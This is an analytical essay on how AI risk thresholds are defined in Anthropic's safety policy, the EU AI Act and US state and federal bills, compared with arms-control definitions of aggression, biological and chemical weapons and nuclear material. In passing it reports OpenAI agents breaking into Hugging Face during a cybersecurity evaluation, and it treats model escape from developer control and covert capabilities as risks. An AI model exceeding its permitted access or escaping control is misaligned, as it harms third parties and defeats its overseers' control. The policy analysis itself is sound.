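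Anthropic explained the rewrite by reporting that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. The company's models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had added safeguards as a precaution, but found that it couldn't make a strong case for other companies and governments to act while it was uncertain about the risk itself.

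People who want legal-style definitions could blame the old wording, since "significantly help" was never precise. With a numerical threshold, the researchers would have known what to measure, but someone would still have had to run the trial.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite, neither of which has much to do with how thresholds are worded. It said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. For the second, it cited RAND's view that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

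Since version 3.0, the thresholds have mainly determined what a developer has to argue. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the lower weapons threshold, for instance, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the model won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also stopped listing required controls for future capability levels, an approach it had found "overly rigid".

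Anthropic now makes these arguments in reports it publishes every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight separate claims to support its assessment of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. One claim is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A critic can dispute one claim and accept the others, which is harder with a single pass-or-fail result. But two critics who accept all the evidence may still disagree about what counts as "unlikely".

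The company kept revising the thresholds after February, and it often made them more specific. The one for automated AI research changed most:

| Version | When a model or the pace of progress meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
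| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much |

Anthropic made the April change because readers had found that the February wording could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. The July change addressed an unresolved case. Suppose progress had been running at 10 units a year and would have slowed to 5, but AI tools kept it at 10. This could meet the threshold under the April wording, because 10 is twice 5, but the July wording requires progress to reach 20. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

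Hart would have predicted almost exactly this, and the revisions look like honest attempts to say what the company meant. But Anthropic also uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Its promises to delay development and its minimum duty to seek outside review of a heavily redacted risk report apply only to such models, so narrowing the threshold in July narrowed both.

The narrower wording doesn't seem to have kept Anthropic below the threshold for long. By 10 November, the company's stock-market filing had changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that relays another organisation's account. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic warned that it hadn't always noticed a large acceleration immediately and might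 miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch.

Even with good data, someone has to judge whether the tasks measured represent AI progress as a whole. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in previous years. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

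### The pledge to pause

Critics object less to the new wording than to Anthropic's removal of commitments that accompanied the old wording. In 2025, Anthropic still pledged not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also pledged to pause training of any equally or more capable model if it couldn't meet the required security standard for a model, until it could.

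Anthropic replaced this in version 3.0 with promises that depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its safeguards fall short of those of its relevant rivals and it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained the risk. Otherwise it makes no firm promise to stop. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

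Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, charges that the company's new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when a developer can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, records the charge and the reply that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to Calvin's wider list of complaints. Amodei pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, including aggressively filtering biological questions and delaying a model called Mythos. Those sacrifices are real, but they were voluntary, and they don't give others a promise they can hold the company to.

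Calvin describes the change accurately, but loose definitions didn't necessarily cause it. The 2025 policy combined loose thresholds with a firm pledge, and Anthropic could have kept both. Still, the two are hard to combine. Under the old policy, the company had to treat a model as over the threshold whenever it couldn't show otherwise. This happens often when a threshold is vague, so attaching a strict consequence to one can force a company to act on many models that are actually safe. Anthropic could accept this while the safeguards were, in its words, available "at reasonable costs". It didn't expect the same of the higher levels, and it gave up the unconditional pledge there.

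More precise thresholds might have reduced these false alarms, but they wouldn't have made the strictest safeguards easier to build or stopped Anthropic's board from approving a new policy.

Anthropic did slow down later in the year. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that he presented the delay as a voluntary step to meet higher safety standards, not as a response to an incident. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

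Supporters of judgement can fairly cite this as caution that no fixed rule required. Anthropic had written in its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where its formal promises didn't apply. But the company was also free to choose the standard it had to meet and how long to wait. Amodei himself wants more than voluntary delays, and Mathur reports that he used the same essay to call for a law letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable.

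## The case for a broad standard backed by a precise trigger

Amodei's proposed law would have to define which companies a regulator may inspect and which models it may stop. Many people who draft AI laws use a different kind of definition for each. A precise trigger, usually an amount of training compute, determines only which companies must be examined, while a broad standard describes the danger that would justify stopping a model.

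Suppose that police may take any dangerous vehicle off the road, and that they also pull over every lorry above 40 tonnes to check its brakes. Weight is a sensible way to choose which lorries to check, even though weight alone doesn't make a lorry dangerous, because a weighbridge measures it in seconds and a heavy lorry does more damage when its brakes fail. If the limit is slightly wrong, a safe lorry is delayed by twenty minutes. The same error would be intolerable if the police scrapped every lorry over the limit.

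Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, recommend pairing a broad standard with a precise trigger for AI. They call compute an "excellent initial filter" and want capability evaluations to follow it. They concede that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, just as a 65 mph speed limit could have been 66. But developers' compute totals often differ by a factor of ten, so most companies will know which side of the line they are on.

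A precise trigger lets developers know before training whether their model will be examined, and a broad standard lets the examiner use judgement with the evidence available. This approach fails if a dangerous model stays below the trigger and nobody can order an examination, or if officials come to treat the trigger as the definition of danger.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act is the fullest example in force. It places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", including testing, incident reporting and protection against theft. The standard is in Article 51, which puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The trigger is the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that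 a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider proves otherwise.

Under Article 52, a company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. In the same notification, the company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is still classified as a model with systemic risk.

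For a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission has to make the case for designation. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, by weighing seven criteria in an annex to the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users among these criteria. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. The compute threshold therefore determines which party has to make the case, and either party can in principle succeed.

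The standard compares models with each other and doesn't mention harm. The best models would have high-impact capabilities even if they were harmless. And a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might stop meeting the definition once its competitors had moved far enough ahead, even though it would be just as useful to the novice. The crude numerical threshold makes up for this weakness, because the older model's training compute stays above 10^25 FLOP. The Act addresses harm in its separate definition of systemic risk, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights.

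The Commission can also raise or lower the compute figure and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. It will probably need to raise the figure, because a fixed one covers more models each year that are far from the most advanced.

Once a model is in the category, the company has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to do this by defining measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a company might define its tiers by the difficulty of the networks that a model can break into unaided.

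Under the Code, the developer therefore supplies the precision that people who favour legal-style definitions want. The Commission's AI Office can challenge a poorly chosen tier, but it cannot point to an official figure that the developer should have used, because the Code doesn't contain one.

### How the number took over in American drafts

American drafts have mostly started with a similar mixture of a broad standard and a numerical trigger, and ended with only the trigger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, had a broad definition based on danger, covering models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for instance by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who wanted weapons of mass destruction. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

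The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for which developers had to report to the government. Until it did, a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations applied, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations* points out that this placeholder was the sole test for general-purpose models. The department proposed a rule but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the broad definition never determined who had to report.

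California's SB 1047 went through the same change in a few months of 2024. The version the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. This second test was meant to catch efficient models that reached the same ability with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the second test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

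Under the May text, a model was covered if it met either test. Under the final text, as amended, it had to meet both, so the law's coverage would have narrowed as computing became cheaper. If a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations cost $200 million in 2024 and the price of computing then fell by three quarters, an identical run would cost $50 million and fall outside the law. A state agency could have adjusted the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

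Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism was fair for the final text but much weaker for the May version. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure and has no alternative capability test.

Legislators choose a number over an open-ended capability test because the test would make it harder for companies to know whether a law applies to them, and for legislators to assure small firms that it doesn't. The number can work without a broad standard for coverage, as long as somebody can update it. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", and expect legislators to leave it out unless someone champions it.

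The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, goes further toward this approach than any other bill in Congress. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A Commerce Department official could raise that figure but not lower it, and would have to aim for a level that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

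More efficient algorithms usually call for a lower threshold. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a quarter of the compute, the official would want to reduce the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25 but could not. The bill's drafters may have feared that a regulator would gradually extend the law to ordinary software. Arnold and Bernardo suggest addressing this with a purpose clause, which would limit updates to, for example, the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named danger. The FRONTIER Act already contains something close to such a clause, so the ban on lowering the threshold adds little protection and removes the more useful power.

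### Three states and the meaning of "catastrophic"

States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that an earlier federal draft, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, largely copied the definitions in the California and New York laws. The main exceptions to this pattern are the EU's Act and the framework Anthropic (2026) proposed to governments in June.

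| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company size | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | No test | No figure |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue for the heavier duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
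| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | For the heavier duties, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | As in California |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | As in California |

Whether a rule joins its tests with "and" or "or" affects which developers it covers. A laboratory might spend $2 billion a year, have trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sell nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover it because of its spending. In California it would owe only the lighter duties of a smaller developer, and the FRONTIER Act would also exempt it from publishing a safety framework. A company with $2 billion in AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered in Europe and under Anthropic's framework, but not in California or under the FRONTIER Act.

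In the American laws, the definition of catastrophic risk still contains the broad standard, and its figures make it look more exact than it is. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the listed harm, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people is perhaps foreseeable, but two competent lawyers could disagree about whether it is material.

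The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind: help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A thousand separate incidents that each killed one person wouldn't qualify. The law sets out no calculation behind the figure of 50. New York's legislature first chose 100 deaths or serious injuries, then adopted California's number when it amended its own law.

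These figures are far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI had in mind when it set its thresholds. A model could therefore present a catastrophic risk under California law without coming near OpenAI's level of harm.

California's trigger also falls short of the third position, because it doesn't lead to an outside examination. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported the law, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other companies already did. Illinois also requires an auditor, but the auditor only checks whether a company keeps its own commitments.

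The FRONTIER Act is more ambitious. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comes closest to the design that Arnold and Bernardo recommend, in which a numerical threshold determines what is covered and a judgement follows. The judgement would be very hard, though, because an assessor would have to weigh faster drug discovery, for example, against a small chance of a pandemic, and the definition gives no method for comparing them.

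### The bill Anthropic proposed

So far, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion have only determined which dangers a developer must plan for. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would also use these figures to help decide when the government may stop a model.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes the bill's main terms from a Politico report. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above either figure, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework had listed a fourth danger, automated research that could speed up the other three. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing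 an assessment to report an imminent danger to the department.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or one used for large-scale fraud. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law and was willing to reconsider it. He added that it wouldn't remove companies' liability or the government's other tools, such as its national security powers. That seems to conflict with the reported ban on suspensions by other agencies, though it may be true of powers that stop short of suspension.

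Cimino's answer about California is accurate, but the borrowed words serve a different purpose in the new bill. Under SB 53, a low figure means that a developer must write about more dangers, which is a modest burden. In the new bill, the same figure is the minimum that officials must prove to a court when they use the power to halt models. A legislator could reasonably want different numbers for the two purposes.

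*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the blogger thezvi, tests the threshold on a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, so he concludes that it "would not trigger anything". This seems to misread the threshold, which concerns the risk of future harm. Commerce could have argued that agents able to break into one company might next break into a hospital network, though a judge might not have accepted this. Cimino says that the draft also requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

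That depends more on the burden of proof than on the figures. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, in thezvi, includes reactions from several people who had read the leaked text. Calvin, the critic who objected to Anthropic's dropped pledge, reports that Commerce would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The draft would require the court to consider harm to the developer, but not harm to the public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns.

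The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order before holding a hearing. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. A court could generally review the matter only after the final order, and could overturn that order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary.

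The two proposals also differ over "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is a year away, so a model that gives novices real help with a pathogen might qualify before anyone has tried to use it. If a judge gave "imminent" its everyday meaning in Anthropic's draft, Commerce might have to show that somebody was about to release the pathogen. The threshold would then lose the main advantage of a capability threshold, which is that it applies before anyone misuses the capability.

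Anthropic has a serious argument for involving a judge. A government that can stop a model at once can also use the threat to punish a company it dislikes. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they distrust the executive branch. Letting a judge order a halt within hours, on a lower standard of proof, would address much of this concern. Cimino himself says the bar must not be so high that "the power never gets used when it's needed".

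Precise conditions can also fail to cover the incident that prompted them. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, are offered to third parties, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill would apparently not have covered it.

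### From principles to rules

The two kinds of definition can also be combined by using them in sequence. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues propose that governments begin with high-level principles for safe development, closely supervise how companies apply them, and build their own expertise. As regulators learn which practices work, they can turn the principles into specific rules. The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that developers are for now best placed to invent safety practices.

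This approach fits Kaplow's argument, since it postpones the work of writing rules until someone knows what they should contain. Its weak point is the first stage, when a regulator with little expertise has to supervise companies that know much more, under principles vague enough for those companies to interpret. If the regulator never gains the staff or authority for the second stage, the companies keep that freedom indefinitely.

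A law can reduce this danger by setting deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and make them review those requirements every year. Bullock reads Anthropic's draft as granting almost no rulemaking power, so its principles would have no obvious route to becoming rules. Even an American agency with that power would face legal obstacles, because courts no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes and expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major importance. *Legal Considerations* recommends taking both doctrines into account when deciding how much of a definition to leave to an agency.

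Senators were considering a version of the first stage in September 2026, when they discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This "duty of care" is a very broad legal standard. A day after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. The two ideas are compatible, but the letter reflects the campaigners' fear that a duty to be reasonable means little if the industry's own habits define what is reasonable.

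No federal bill had become law by late November, Tam reports. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may still move faster. Trahan has since outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. If that version passed, companies might have to satisfy a federal standard and several state standards with different triggers.

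### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for moving the trigger from the model to the company. They think many of the dangers come from a developer's overall conduct, including how it uses unreleased models internally and how well it protects its research secrets. A law that starts with a particular model can overlook this conduct. It can also become outdated when developers find new ways to train models, whereas a company at the frontier will probably still be spending enormous sums. They suggest spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

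Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute for now. They think the unusual risks come from the models' characteristics, and that the companies building them vary too much for size to be a good guide. The disagreement may matter less than it seems for a trigger that only selects who gets examined, because the same few companies lead on both measures. It matters most for unusual developers. For example, a spending test would miss a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and would catch a rich company that builds only modest ones.

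A poorly chosen company measure can work worse than compute as a trigger. One threshold in a draft statute by Ball is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States. That would be a reasonable way to find products that affect many people, but a poor way to find dangerous capabilities, because a laboratory that kept its most powerful model for its own researchers would have no outside users.

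Most recent proposals use both kinds of trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's size determines how much outside scrutiny it gets, but an emergency order applies to a named model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of that model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer couldn't escape the order by training a smaller copy below the compute threshold. But the Secretary would have no power to issue an order against a model below the threshold that was dangerous from the start and unrelated to any larger one.

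## How arms control and intelligence work have argued over definitions

In the 1920s, diplomats trying to outlaw wars of aggression worried about gaps in legal definitions. If they listed the forbidden acts, a government could attack its neighbour in some way not on the list, but without a list it could deny that its attack was aggression.

### A trap and a signpost

In September 1927 the Assembly of the League of Nations condemned wars of aggression without defining them. When a member of the British parliament asked about the omission that November, the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, said the Assembly had been wise. "It is easier to recognise wars of aggression than to define them," he said, according to Hansard (1927), the record of parliamentary debates. He thought tests fixed in advance might trap the innocent side. Later that month he made the argument in its famous form, saying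 a definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a signpost for the guilty".

Suppose a treaty condemns whichever state first sends troops across a border. It would condemn a country that sees an invasion force gathering and strikes it first. The country that gathered the force could escape blame by provoking or faking a border raid, then invading while claiming to be the injured party.

The Soviet government took the opposite view and proposed a list of aggressive acts to the Disarmament Conference in 1933. A conference committee turned the proposal into a draft meant to determine aggression "in a definite, practical and direct manner" (reproduced in *Defining International Aggression*). The conference never adopted a treaty, but in July the Soviet Union agreed to the list with several of its neighbours. According to the preamble to their *Convention for the Definition of Aggression*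 (1933), the purpose of defining aggression as specifically as possible was to remove any pretext for justifying it.

Article II, reproduced in *Crime of Aggression*, defined the aggressor as the first state to declare war on another state, invade it, attack its territory, ships or aircraft, blockade its coast, or support armed bands that had invaded it. Another article ruled out political, military and economic excuses, and an annex gave examples of such excuses, such as a revolution in the other country.

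The Soviet Union invaded Poland in September 1939 and Finland that November. Both countries were parties to the convention. The Soviet Union claimed that the Polish state had ceased to exist and that the Soviet army had to protect the Ukrainians and Belarusians who lived there. It accused Finland of shelling Soviet troops at the village of Mainila, an incident that most historians think the Soviets staged.

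The definition partly worked. Outsiders could easily tell that sending an army into Finland was aggression, and the League expelled the Soviet Union within three weeks. But the country that had proposed the list broke it twice in three months, and the other parties had no way to stop it. Mainila also looks like an example of Chamberlain's signpost, since a rule about who acted first gives an attacker a reason to make the victim seem to have done so, though the Soviets would probably have wanted a pretext even without the rule.

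The June 1967 war is a better test of the trap. Israeli aircraft destroyed much of the Egyptian air force on the ground, which on its face makes Israel the aggressor under the 1933 list. But Egypt had already closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. If that was a blockade, Egypt had committed a listed act first. The list would have narrowed the argument to what counts as a blockade, but would not have ended it.

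A definition adds little in obvious cases. Hartley Shawcross, the British chief prosecutor at Nuremberg, told the tribunal in December 1945 that the controversy over defining aggression was academic, because every definition covered what Germany had done. A definition matters most in cases like the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, which are also the cases its drafters find hardest to settle.

### A list that the judge may set aside

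The United Nations spent more than twenty years on the same problem and ended with a compromise. Article 1 of the General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) defines aggression in general terms as the use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. A later article lists acts much like those of 1933, but the list isn't exhaustive. The preamble also cites the UN Charter, under which the Security Council determines whether aggression has occurred.

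The rule about who acted first survived only as a presumption. Under Article 2 of the UN General Assembly's text, the first use of force in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, but the Security Council may decide otherwise based on other circumstances. This answers Chamberlain's warning that a definition would trap the innocent. The Council can excuse a state that struck first for good reason, or one whose patrol crossed a border by mistake. It can also condemn acts that the text does not list.

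The delegates in 1974 had to bargain over individual words. The 1933 treaty had covered states that merely supported armed bands. According to *Definition of Aggression*, a history in the United Nations' online law library, the delegates reached agreement by limiting the text to "sending" such groups, and some governments attached their own interpretations.

According to the same history, the Council has "rarely if ever" used the definition as guidance, which was its stated purpose. Courts have used it more. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Nicaragua. The United States, which had withdrawn from the case by then, had justified the attacks partly on the ground that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador. The court relied on the clause about sending armed bands, a compromise diplomats had made to reach consensus, in holding that supplying weapons was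 not an armed attack. In 2010 governments copied the list of acts into the statute of the International Criminal Court, where it now defines a crime for which a leader can go to prison.

The Council's discretion matters only if the Council is willing to use it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia vetoed the Council's draft resolution. The following week the General Assembly recalled the 1974 definition and deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly can't order a state to withdraw. The International Criminal Court can't try Russian leaders for aggression either, because Russia never joined it. Leaving the judgement open answered the objection that a list is too rigid, but it also left the decision to a body in which any of five governments can veto a resolution against itself.

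No higher authority can apply a definition to a state against its will, but a legislature can bind an AI developer that never agreed to the wording and send inspectors to its offices. The failures of 1939 and 2022 are therefore weak evidence against a statutory threshold. They are more relevant to a company's own safety framework, which is a promise the company both makes and interprets.

### Banning a purpose, then adding lists

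Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the parties from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The convention does not list forbidden agents or set a permitted weight. Lawyers call the first ban a general purpose criterion because legality depends on purpose, so a flask of anthrax that is legal in a vaccine laboratory would be illegal in a weapons plant.

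This wording suits biology well. The ban automatically covers microbes that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. A weight limit would mean little, because a technician can grow a large batch from a tiny sample within days. But an inspector who finds a flask of microbes has learned very little until someone establishes its purpose.

The convention didn't set up an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outsiders argued for over a decade about whether to believe them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The programme was illegal under any reading of the convention, and a list of agents wouldn't have given anyone access to the facilities, so it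 would be unfair to blame the loose definition for what happened.

The wording matters more when people disagree honestly. In the late 1990s the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how such a weapon would spread its contents. The bomblet held no live agent, and the aim was defensive. American officials disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed it, since the treaty's article on weapons has no express exception for defence. Under a purpose test, one side could describe the work as studying a threat and the other as building a bomb.

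Between 1995 and 2001, governments tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia wanted agreed definitions of key terms and threshold quantities for dangerous agents. Several Western governments resisted, because a state that held just under the threshold could claim to be complying, whatever its intentions. The United States rejected the draft agreement in July 2001 on other grounds, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

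The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that a treaty can have numbers without giving up the purpose test. It defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. It then adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may visit:

| Schedule | Example | Main limits |
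|---|---|---|
| 1: chemicals with few peaceful uses | Sarin | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medical or protective purposes |
| 2: chemicals with some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | A plant must be declared above 1 tonne a year, and inspectors may visit above 10 tonnes |
| 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 tonnes |

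A government must declare a factory that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics, but the factory won't get a routine inspection. If the owner fills shells with 5 tonnes of it, the phosgene is a chemical weapon even though the amount is far below the limits for declaration and inspection. Staying below the quantities in Schedules 2 and 3 never makes a weapon legal. Those quantities direct a limited number of inspectors to the plants where a mistake or deception would matter most, and Arnold and Bernardo gave training compute the same role.

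The purpose test has covered chemicals that were not on the lists. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because industry uses so much of it, yet international investigators could treat its use against Syrian towns as a breach of the convention. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018 wasn't listed either. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first time in the treaty's 22 years they had extended a schedule. If the lists had been the whole definition, a state could have made the agent legally until then.

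The purpose test also has a weakness in its exception for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments then argued for almost two decades about whether policing could justify such chemicals. In 2021 the convention's members voted that spraying drugs of this kind isn't consistent with law enforcement, though ten countries voted against. They settled the question by interpreting an existing phrase, without amending the treaty.

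### How much plutonium is significant?

The nuclear case has the most exact number. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments aren't taking material for bombs. Its agreements call for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but don't define either phrase. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group of technical experts worked on the definitions for several years and recommended figures in 1977. The group described the figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

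In its current glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for material lost in manufacture. Inspectors use them to plan their work at a plant. They should be able to conclude that nobody removed 8 kg or more of plutonium during an accounting period, whether all at once or gradually.

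In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figures were far too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki reportedly contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Cochran and Paine calculated that the same design with only 3 kg would still produce a 1,000-tonne explosion, and that more skilled designers could do the same with 1 kg. The United States had tested bombs with about 1 to 2 kg of plutonium in 1951. They wanted the agency to cut its figures about eightfold, to below the amounts at which American regulators required the strictest protection against theft.

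| Material | IAEA significant quantity | Strictest US licensing rules in 1995 | Cochran and Paine's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 2 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 2 kg | 1 kg |
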